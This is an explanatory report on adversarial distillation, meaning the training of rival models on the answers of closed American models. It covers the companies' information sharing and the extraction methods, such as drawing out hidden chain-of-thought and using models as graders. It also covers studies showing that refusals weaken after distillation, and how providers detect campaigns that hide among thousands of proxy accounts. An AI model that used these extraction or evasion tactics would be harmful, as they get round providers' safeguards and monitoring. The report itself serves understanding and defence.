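# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information against Chinese copying of their AI models

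## What Bloomberg reported in April 2026, and the background

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, but they share information to detect Chinese developers who train rival models on the answers of American ones. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, April 6, 2026) brought the arrangement to wide notice. The companies share the information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. They are targeting what they call adversarial distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs without the owner's permission, usually in breach of the owner's terms of service.

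OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it takes part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, and the rest of the account comes from people whom Bloomberg did not name. Public statements support some of it. Anthropic had already stated in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post of February 23, that it was sharing "technical indicators" with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. An indicator is a piece of evidence, such as a network address or a repeated prompt pattern, that helps others recognise the same actor. The post did not mention the Forum. In June, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that every member firm is party to the Forum's voluntary agreement on sharing information. Neither Anthropic nor Meserole specified which companies share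 what information about distillation with each other, and the April report relied on its unnamed sources for those details.

Bloomberg also reported an estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit, without attributing it to any named person or agency. Any such figure depends on a guess about how many customers would have paid for an American model if no cheaper Chinese one had existed, so readers cannot check it from the total alone.

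Retellings soon dropped these qualifications. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* attributed the loss estimate to "US authorities" without qualification and described it as lost revenue rather than profit. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said the three firms "announced plans" on April 6 and would report publicly on Chinese efforts. The firms had announced nothing that day, and two of them would not comment. Chinese state media, quoted in Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026), took Bloomberg's report as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress".

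Bloomberg reported that the companies were still sharing less than they might because they were unsure how much American antitrust law, which restricts coordination between competitors, allows them to tell one another. Two months later, Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on this.

The other reservation was that the companies had not shown how far Chinese progress depends on distillation. Anthropic had asserted in February that it depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But Anthropic's evidence was traffic on its own service, which can show that somebody collected answers but not how much training on them improved a Chinese model. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, made a similar point to a Senate committee on April 22. She said there was strong evidence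 that Chinese companies distil American models, but that it was unclear from public information how much this speeds them up (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

### Distillation, and when it breaks the rules

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, learns from examples. During training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model reproduces the patterns in the examples. In distillation, the examples come from another model, called the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and trains its own model, called the student, on the questions paired with the teacher's answers.

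Researchers at Google developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. They wanted to transfer the abilities of a large model to a small one that costs less to run, and companies still use distillation for this. Toner gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from its larger Gemini models and sells as a fast, cheap option. Google owns both models, so it needs nobody's permission. Developers now also use distillation more loosely, to produce training data in bulk, because good data is scarce and a strong model can write a lot of it. The Decoder counts Stanford University's Alpaca model among the first demonstrations that a cheap model could learn this way from somebody else's model.

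Whether an outsider may do this depends first on whether the teacher model is open-weight or closed. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama family, and run it on their own machines, under a licence that may or may not allow distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a short guide for the industry, counts distillation under a permissive open-source licence as authorised. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers never see its parameters. They pay for answers through a chat application or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the model and receive its answers.

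Distillation is therefore a different kind of problem from a break-in. To steal a closed model outright, an intruder would have to copy the file of its parameters, which Toner puts at several terabytes for today's leading models, whereas a distiller needs only an account. The distiller also gets less. Toner stresses that nobody can take a whole model this way, and that the collected answers are one ingredient in a longer training process, letting a developer shorten or skip some of its phases.

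A distiller differs from an ordinary paying customer mainly in breaking the terms of service, the contract that every user accepts. All three companies treat it as a breach to use their models' answers to train a competing model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that Google Cloud sells distillation as a service, but that distilling from Gemini without permission violates Google's terms.

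Anthropic's February post gives a simple example of unauthorised copying. A user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data, with its full reasoning. Any business might send that request. But according to Anthropic, variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic's interpretation is that the sender was collecting worked answers to train another model. Such copying is hard to detect partly because a single exchange looks the same whether or not the customer is honest.

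The companies describe the practice in harsher terms than the rule they mainly invoke would suggest. Google's analysts call it a form of intellectual property theft, and the phrase "distillation attack" is now common in writing on the subject. Toner calls what the three companies identified a contractual violation, and adds only that copying a competitor's training data through its model could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

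Which uses are acceptable is also less settled than the vocabulary suggests. Academics routinely distil commercial models for research, and Toner reports that people in the field largely accept this as long as the resulting model does not compete with the original. But Google's analysts listed both researchers and private companies among those whose extraction attempts they had disrupted.

### The Frontier Model Forum

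Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on July 26, 2023. Anthropic (2023) described it as an industry body for the "safe and responsible development of frontier AI models", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum said at the time that both had to show that they were building or deploying such models and had a record of building safety measures into them. Firms that join must also promise funding for at least three years, according to the Forum's *Membership*. Meserole still counted the same six members in June 2026.

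All six are American, and they do not include xAI, whose Grok model Toner lists among the frontier systems. Bloomberg named only three of them as sharing information about distillation, but at least two of the others, Amazon and Microsoft, have an obvious role. Both run large cloud platforms that sell access to other companies' models, and Anthropic has traced networks of fraudulent accounts that reached Claude through third-party clouds as well as through its own API.

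The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund it through fees, their representatives make up its operating board, and it does not lobby. It works on good practice and standards, safety research, and sharing information among companies, governments, academics and civil society. Its main concern is large risks to public safety from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from advanced cyberattacks.

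Commercial copying does not obviously belong on that list, but the Forum argues that it does because a student can pick up a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A company that sells a model trains it to refuse requests such as help with a pathogen, and may add filters around it. A developer who trains a student on the model's answers about coding or chemistry gets the skill and does not have to rebuild the refusals. If that developer then releases the student as an open-weight model, anybody can use it without supervision. The argument is plausible, but how well it holds for a given student depends on what safety training its developer adds.

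It is also convenient for the members. The firms that fund and govern the Forum lose customers to cheaper Chinese models, and Bloomberg's sources described a loss of profit. Both motives can be real. But the Forum is not independent of its members, who have a lot of money at stake, so its account of the danger is best read as theirs.

### From DeepSeek's R1 to the April report

The public dispute began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 matched or beat leading American models on a range of tests and cost a fraction as much to build. On January 27, shares of technology companies tied to AI lost almost a trillion dollars in value.

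Two days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, warned OpenAI, and the two companies opened an inquiry. So one company was already warning another about suspected distillation, though the two were business partners rather than rivals.

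OpenAI said publicly that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, went further and told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of this, but he did not give any. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions. Its own research on R1 described an authorised form of distillation, in which DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher and other developers' open models as the students.

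On March 28, 2025, the Forum announced its agreement on sharing information among members. Anthropic then acted alone. It already refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could get around this through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), dated September 4, closed its service to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it does not serve, wherever that organisation operates. Anthropic's reasons were mostly about national security, because Chinese law can compel firms to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also cited the risk that such customers might use distillation to advance their own models.

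In February 2026, all three American companies went on record about the copying of their models within eleven days. On February 12, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of continuing to distil its models by increasingly well-disguised means, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own findings the same day. It described extraction attempts by companies and researchers all over the world, but named no Chinese developer as responsible for any of them. Anthropic followed on February 23 with the most detailed of the three accounts, accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large copying campaigns against Claude.

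The Frontier Model Forum issued its guide to adversarial distillation on the same day as Anthropic's post. No earlier title mentions distillation in the Forum's *Publications*, a dated list that goes back to the Forum's founding.

Bloomberg's report followed six weeks later and described the companies as having "begun working together", which probably places the start too late. In February, Anthropic had already said that "industry partners" had helped confirm who was behind some of the campaigns, because they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The Forum's agreement was almost a year old by then. Bloomberg's April report was the first to publicly describe all this as a single effort, in which three named rivals shared information through one channel to target Chinese developers.

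## How a model is copied through its answers

A company that runs a copying campaign collects a large file of questions and a closed model's answers, which it must then use to train a better model of its own. How well this works depends on how much of the closed model's behaviour shows in its answers and on what the model being trained can already do.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

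A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read all of these probabilities. *EvoOPD* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models such as GPT and Gemini generally return only the text.

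Google's 2015 method requires the teacher's probabilities because the student learns to match them. Having a teacher generate training data is a cruder and older idea, which *KDFP* (2026) traces to work by Bucilua and colleagues in 2006.

In both cases the developer adjusts the student's parameters to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. With access to the probabilities, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For one prompt and one answer it is

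$$L_{\text{prob}}(\theta)=\sum_{t}\sum_{v\in V} p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{p(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{q_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $t$ counts the positions in the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. $V$ is the vocabulary and $v$ is any token in it. The teacher gives $v$ probability $p$, and the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives it probability $q_\theta$. The loss is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability.

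With text alone, the developer knows which token the teacher wrote at each position, $y_t$, but not how likely the alternatives were. The loss is then the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's answer:

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\ln q_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This number is small when the student would probably have written the same answer itself. The sum covers only the tokens of the answer, because the student has to learn to answer prompts, not write them. *SODA* (2026) describes this training method as the dominant approach to distilling closed models. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), for example, researchers trained students this way on 4,000 teacher answers.

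An example with a vocabulary of three words shows the difference. Suppose the prompt is "Tomorrow will be", and the models give the next word these probabilities:

| Word | Teacher | Student | Correction from probabilities | Correction after the teacher writes "sunny" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| mild | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| wet | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The last two columns show how one step of training changes the student's raw score for each word, up to a constant factor. With the teacher's probabilities, the loss is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.50. The correction raises "sunny", lowers "wet" and leaves "mild" unchanged, because the student's probability for "mild" already matches the teacher's. With text, the student receives only the word "sunny". The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and the correction wrongly lowers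 "mild" as well as "wet". One time in ten the teacher will write "wet", and the correction will then raise "wet" even though the student's probability for it is already too high.

These errors cancel out over many answers. If the teacher answered the same prompt repeatedly, the text loss would average 1.40, which is the KL divergence of 0.50 plus a constant of 0.90 that depends only on the teacher. So the same student is ideal under both losses, but the distiller needs many sampled answers to learn what it could read directly from the probabilities. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, and a distiller often has only one answer to each prompt. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the strict sense is impossible through an API for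 this reason. He argues that "synthetic data" better describes what developers do.

Copying text also leaves the student poorly prepared for its own mistakes, because it practises by continuing the teacher's sentences but in use has to continue its own. Developers who own the teacher can fix this with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities show, token by token, where it went wrong. DeepSeek does this with its own models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate experts in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained one student on all of them by minimising the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of $p$ and $q$ in the formula. A distiller with only API access needs a substitute for the teacher's probabilities, which several known methods provide.

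### The methods on the Forum's list

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), the guide to adversarial distillation published on February 23, describes five methods. Three use the teacher model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its final answer.

The simplest method is to get the teacher model to show its reasoning. The final answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model almost nothing about how to reach it. The reasoning may run to thousands of tokens, and the student learns from each one. Companies usually hide the full chain of thought from customers, so distillers ask for the reasoning as part of the answer. Anthropic reported a variant in which distillers asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. This reconstruction may not match what the model computed, but a student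 can still learn from it.

In critiquing, the distiller asks the teacher to find faults in a chain of thought and improve it. The Forum is concerned that the feedback reveals how the teacher structures its reasoning. If the chain of thought comes from the student, the feedback can also substitute for on-policy distillation, because the teacher is correcting the student's own mistakes. *EvoOPD* builds a training method on this. In its experiments, the most useful kind of feedback changed as the student improved, which gives a distiller a reason to keep requesting critiques throughout training.

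Distillers also use the teacher as an automatic grader. They give it another model's answers to grade and ask it to explain its criteria, how it spots errors and how it weighs factors. The Forum focuses on the value of these explanations, but the grades alone can also train a student model.

Synthetic data generation, the broadest category, covers any training on prompts paired with the teacher's responses. The prompts can be as valuable as the responses. Anthropic said that some distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for a student to practise on. Lambert wrote in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that good prompts are often the hardest part to get.

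The remaining method trains the student against a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The Forum's description closely resembles a technique that Microsoft researchers had published three months earlier: Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, set it up as a game between the two models:

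$$\max_{G}\,\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\ln\sigma\big(D(y)-D(G(x))\big)\big]$$

$G$ is the student and $G(x)$ its answer to prompt $x$, while $y$ is the teacher's answer to the same prompt. The discriminator $D$ gives each answer a score, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collected prompts and answers. The discriminator is trained to widen the gap between the scores, and the student is trained to close it. The distiller needs to collect the teacher's answers only once. Everything after that happens on the distiller's own machines, where the teacher's owner cannot see it.

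According to the Forum, distillers mostly want mathematical and scientific reasoning, agentic coding (writing and running software over many steps), the ability to interpret images and diagrams, and general problem-solving. The Forum acknowledges that people also use all these methods for harmless purposes.

### What students gain, and why grades can teach more than answers

In published experiments, student models trained only to copy a teacher model's text made modest gains. Ye and colleagues trained five open models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts taken from real chatbot conversations. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, scored the results. The weakest student gained most from plain copying, rising from 44.0 to 47.6. The strongest rose only from 50.0 to 50.6, and its score on a set of instructions from a different source fell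 from 49.1 to 48.2. The copying students reproduced more of the teacher's short word sequences than students trained against a discriminator, but scored lower, which suggests that they had partly learned the teacher's phrasing.

With the discriminator, the strongest student, a model with 14 billion parameters, reached 52.1, slightly above GPT-5-Chat's 51.7. But the student had started within two points of its teacher on a test that barely distinguished the two, so the higher score does not show that it is as capable as GPT-5.

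*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), by Hong, Wang and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese technology company Tencent, compared several kinds of help a teacher model can give a student model. The student was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. The researchers trained it on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

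| What the teacher supplied | Teacher | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 24.2% |
| Answers to copy | Qwen3-30B | 26.7% |
| Probabilities for the student's own tokens | Qwen3-30B | 47.9% |
| Grades against a list of criteria | Qwen3-30B | 63.3% |
| Answers for training a discriminator | GPT-5.2 | 27.5% |
| One overall grade per attempt | GPT-5.2 | 62.5% |
| Grades against a list of criteria | GPT-5.2 | 65.0% |

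Copying and the discriminator barely helped. The researchers suggest that the discriminator may have failed because it could distinguish a weak student's mathematics from the teacher's so easily that its scores no longer separated better attempts from worse ones. Grading worked far better than either method, and far better even than training on the teacher's probabilities.

Grading works through reinforcement learning. The student attempts each problem several times, the teacher marks the attempts, and training makes the student more likely to produce attempts like those that earned above-average marks. This reinforces the best of what the student already does, whereas a copied answer shows how the teacher would have solved the problem, perhaps in a way that is beyond the student.

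The most successful version used a rubric, or list of criteria. For each problem, the teacher wrote four answers of its own, compared them with eight attempts by the student, and drew up between four and twelve criteria, giving each a weight $w_k$. It then checked every attempt against them. The reward for attempt $i$ was the weighted share of criteria that it met:

$$r_i=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,v_{i,k}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

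where $v_{i,k}$ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not. One problem asked, in effect, when $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ is a multiple of 2024. It never is, because the first three terms always add up to an even number, which makes the whole expression odd. One attempt factorised the expression correctly but missed the general argument, and met criteria worth 17 of 22 points, or 0.77. Another guessed 337 after an invented derivation and got 5 of 22, or 0.23. When the teacher gave each attempt a single overall grade, the two came out much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

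Grading's advantage over copying is smaller per request than it appears in the table. Rubric grading takes about thirteen requests per problem: four for the teacher's answers, one for the rubric and eight for the marking. With Qwen3-30B as teacher, it gained 39 points, or 3 per request. Copying gained 2.5 points, with only one request per problem if it used one answer for each. It would have to keep gaining at that rate with each further answer to catch up, which seems unlikely. The single overall grade needed only eight requests per problem and gained nearly 5 points per request, though with a stronger teacher. Grades are also shorter than worked solutions, and API customers pay by the token. Hong and colleagues put the API cost of a full training run with the rubric at about $1,500.

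Much of the jump from 24% to 65% probably came from drawing out an ability the student already had, because with its thinking mode on, it solved 70.4% of the problems before any of this training. Rubric grading by GPT-5.2 raised that score to 75.4%. The large gains are also less striking because they were in mathematics, where a program can check final answers without any teacher. On medical questions, which a program cannot check this way, the student's score rose only from 83.3 to 84.9.

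Lambert doubts that grading by American models explains much of what Chinese developers have achieved. He calls graders in reinforcement learning "messy", expects them to improve models only modestly, and thinks the strongest models cost too much to use this way. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, but the requests were spread across many accounts, and Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that the grades were used in a live training run.

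### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in the three Chinese campaigns it described in February, and attributed about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek. It did not say how long the exchanges were. If each was 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would total 300 million.

Both amounts are tiny compared with the text a model learns from in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The 32 billion tokens would be about 0.2% of that, and DeepSeek's own 0.3 billion about 0.002%. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 33 trillion tokens for the larger V4 model, which roughly halves both shares.

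The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 1% to 3% of V3's pretraining data. Longer exchanges are plausible because much of the traffic concerned coding. But a coding program typically resends its files and earlier steps with each request, so Claude may have written only a small part of that text.

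The usefulness of the text should be judged against the size of a fine-tuning set, not a pretraining set. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge of language and facts, mostly from web pages and books. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of good examples to teach it how to work through problems and use tools, and they use copied answers mostly at this stage. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, so 32 billion tokens is more than a complete set and 0.3 billion is 1.5% of one. Lambert concluded that the two larger campaigns, by Moonshot AI and MiniMax, could meaningfully improve a model after pretraining, and that DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect.

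That may be too dismissive if DeepSeek was collecting grades. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, the student model taught by Qwen3-30B stopped improving after about 6,400 problems, or about 83,000 requests at thirteen per problem. So 150,000 exchanges would be enough for a full experiment of that kind, at least on a small student model.

A little copied text can also make reinforcement learning possible where it would otherwise stall. Suppose a student model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the model will solve fewer than one problem in a hundred and have little success to learn from. If training on copied solutions first raises its success rate to one in ten, it will solve more than half of the problems at least once. Developers call this initial training a cold start. Lambert expects it to help most when a model enters a field where American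 companies are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

A cold start from another developer's model helps but isn't necessary, however. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on other models' output, points out that a student can also make many attempts, keep the best and train on those. This takes more computing power. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without copied reasoning, using only reinforcement learning on the pretrained model. That version reasoned well but mixed languages in its answers.

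Counting tokens doesn't measure their quality either. Lambert reports many cases where a teacher's answers unexpectedly made a student worse, and says teams working on open models have struggled to get good results from the strongest teachers. Often a smaller model was a better teacher.

### Whether refusals and safeguards carry over

The Forum and Anthropic both expect models made by unauthorised distillation to lack the teacher model's safeguards. The Forum warns in its guide that student models with strong coding skills will have learned "little, if any, of the safety training" behind the original model.

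This is clearly true of filters, which are separate programs that copied text cannot reproduce. But a student model can learn refusals if its training data contains them, because refusals are text.

Most student models already refuse some harmful requests, and training them on harmless answers can weaken those refusals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three small open models on the output probabilities of larger ones, using 15,000 ordinary instructions. After training, Google's Gemma complied with 51% of the harmful requests on one test, up from 16%, and Meta's Llama complied with 40% on another, up from 12%. The increase was usually smaller when the researchers left out the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Without them, Gemma complied with only 19%.

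The teacher may not have caused the weaker refusals. When Budathoki and colleagues trained Gemma on the same instructions with reference answers and no teacher, it complied with 53% of the harmful requests. For Gemma, at least, further training on harmless material was enough to weaken refusals. Llama, however, complied with more harmful requests when trained with a teacher (40%) than without one (23%).

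Deliberately copying a model's refusals can also fail. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, most of them attempts to get harmful help. They trained three open models to imitate these responses and tested them on 3,150 other prompts. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. After the training, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Alibaba's Qwen, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama, though Llama's increase could be due to chance. All three models also got worse at school mathematics, by 5 to 8 percentage points.

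The teacher's more careful answers seem to be part of the explanation. About a third of o1-mini's responses handled a sensitive subject safely without simply refusing. When Zhang and colleagues removed these responses, the rate of unsafe answers fell for two of the models. A small student model may learn from the teacher to discuss dangerous subjects without learning where to stop.

Other experiments found that some of a teacher's caution does reach the student. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined two students of DeepSeek's R1 and found that the same opening sentences in their reasoning led both to refuse or to comply, possibly because they had inherited the habit from R1. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of reasoning models with ordinary chat models. The students produced toxic text slightly more often on harmless prompts (20% against 18%) and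 stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%), but they leaked less private information (5% against 22% in one test).

The choice of teacher also affects the student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), researchers used several teachers' reasoning to make students safer, and a larger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student. One 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its general usefulness when it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

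These results support the companies' claim that safeguards do not reliably survive distillation. They are weaker evidence about the models Chinese companies release. In the refusal experiments, the researchers used small student models and tested them right after a short round of training, whereas a company can add its own safety training before release.

The teacher's refusals only partly prevent a student from learning harmful skills. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in harmful ability between the open model and an unrestricted leading model.

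## Detecting a copying campaign and tracing it to a developer

A company that sells access to a closed model sees only the requests that reach its servers, the accounts that sent them and the means of payment, not what customers do with the answers. It must work out from these records whether some of the accounts are collecting training data together, and then which organisation controls them. During 2026 Anthropic publicly attributed copying campaigns to seven Chinese developers, and OpenAI accused two of them. Google described one campaign against Gemini without naming anyone.

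### Signs of a campaign

The first sign is volume. A distiller needs at least thousands of answers, and usually far more, so it sends more requests than most customers do. But it can divide the work among so many accounts that none stands out. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 exchanges each. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from September, describes a later case in which almost 300,000 requests arrived over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, which many programmers exceed in a morning.

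Repetitive prompts can reveal a copying campaign. A training set needs many examples of the same kind, so a distiller tends to write one prompt and change the details. Google Threat Intelligence Group found more than 100,000 prompts of this sort aimed at Gemini. They told the model to keep its "thinking content" in the language of the user's question. Google took this as an attempt to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which customers normally see only in summary. Because the questions covered a wide variety of tasks, Google concluded that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the hidden reasoning.

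Repeated prompts are weak evidence of copying on their own, because any business that builds an application on a model sends the same instructions with every request, sometimes millions of times.

The content of the requests helps to distinguish a distiller from an ordinary business customer. Anthropic looks for traffic that concentrates on a few abilities, especially those most useful for training a model. An insurer's requests are also narrow, but they concern its own policies and customers. A distiller sends one coding or logical reasoning task after another, unrelated to any business, and often asks the model to show its full working.

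The last sign appears only when a company compares accounts. In traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, accounts sent identical request patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Unrelated customers have little reason to behave this way. Anthropic interpreted the behavior as load balancing, which means dividing a large job among many accounts so that it runs faster and more reliably. Dividing the job also makes each account less conspicuous.

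Anthropic has automated much of this search. It runs classifiers, which are programs that separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic, and tools that recognise recurring behaviour. One of these systems detects attempts to draw out Claude's chain of thought, and others look for coordination across large numbers of accounts.

Distillers mainly try to avoid detection by hiding their requests among other people's. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so developers there buy access from proxy services, which pass requests through their own accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of those customers just want to use Claude where it isn't sold, which breaks Anthropic's access rules but doesn't involve copying the model.

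### Why most alarms can be false

Copying accounts are rare, and this makes even a good detector unreliable. Suppose that a company has 1,000,000 accounts and that 1,000 of them are copying its model. Its detector catches 95% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 950 copiers, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 honest accounts. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{950}{950+9{,}990}\approx 0.087$$

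or just under 9%. If a share $b$ of all accounts is copying, and the detector catches a share $s$ of those accounts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the general formula is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

The detector already finds nearly all copiers, so catching more would barely help. For even half of its flags to be right, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

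These figures are invented for illustration. Anthropic gave no error rates for its classifiers in either of its disclosures. But any search for something rare has the same difficulty, which is why companies look for connected groups of accounts before they accuse anyone.

A second, equally accurate detector would raise the share of correct flags to about 90% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but they probably would not be. A firm that uses Claude to sort a million customer complaints, for example, would set off several detectors at once because it sends many requests with one fixed prompt on a single subject.

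Links between accounts are more useful. Suppose investigators have confirmed one copying account and examine 1,000 others that share a payment card or network address with it or its associates. If 100 of these are copying, the original detector flags 95 of them and nine honest accounts, so 91% of its flags are correct. The same detector's flags are more reliable here because copiers are more common among these accounts. A warning from another company can narrow the search in the same way.

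### From a group of accounts to a named developer

After linking accounts to each other, a company still has to find out who controls them. Anthropic said in February that it had done this using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

An IP address identifies the connection a request came from. If it belongs to a developer's own offices or servers, it is strong evidence that the developer is involved. But a proxy service that resells access replaces its customer's address with its own, so investigators can often trace requests only as far as the reseller. Payment details have the same weakness. A shared card can link a hundred accounts, but if the reseller paid, the card doesn't identify the reseller's customer.

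Request metadata is the technical information sent with a request besides its text. It can pass through a reseller if the customer's own software adds it. Anthropic relied on metadata more than any other evidence to name developers, but it did not disclose which details it used. Withholding them is understandable because distillers would remove them, but it keeps the most important evidence from the public.

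Timing can also help link a campaign to a developer. If a group of accounts collects answers about coding for two months and a developer then releases a model that is much better at coding, the sequence fits a copying campaign. But several Chinese developers release coding models every few months, so a single match could easily be a coincidence. Timing is therefore more useful when investigators already suspect a particular developer.

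Developers also reveal their identity when they use the model for other work. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic also reported that Alibaba used Claude to build internal systems for developing models. Requests like these can contain a company's own code and plans, which a reseller's address does not hide. This may be how Anthropic was able to describe some developers' internal systems in such detail.

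Resellers can still mislead an investigator about how much a developer copied. Anthropic found that some accounts carrying Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who attributed all of that traffic to one developer would identify a real culprit but overstate its share. Anthropic did not explain how it divided the traffic among the developers.

### Anthropic's case of February 2026

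In its post of February 23, Anthropic expressed high confidence in attributing three campaigns to three developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Main evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grades for other answers; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
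| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers by AI agents; coding and data analysis; computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
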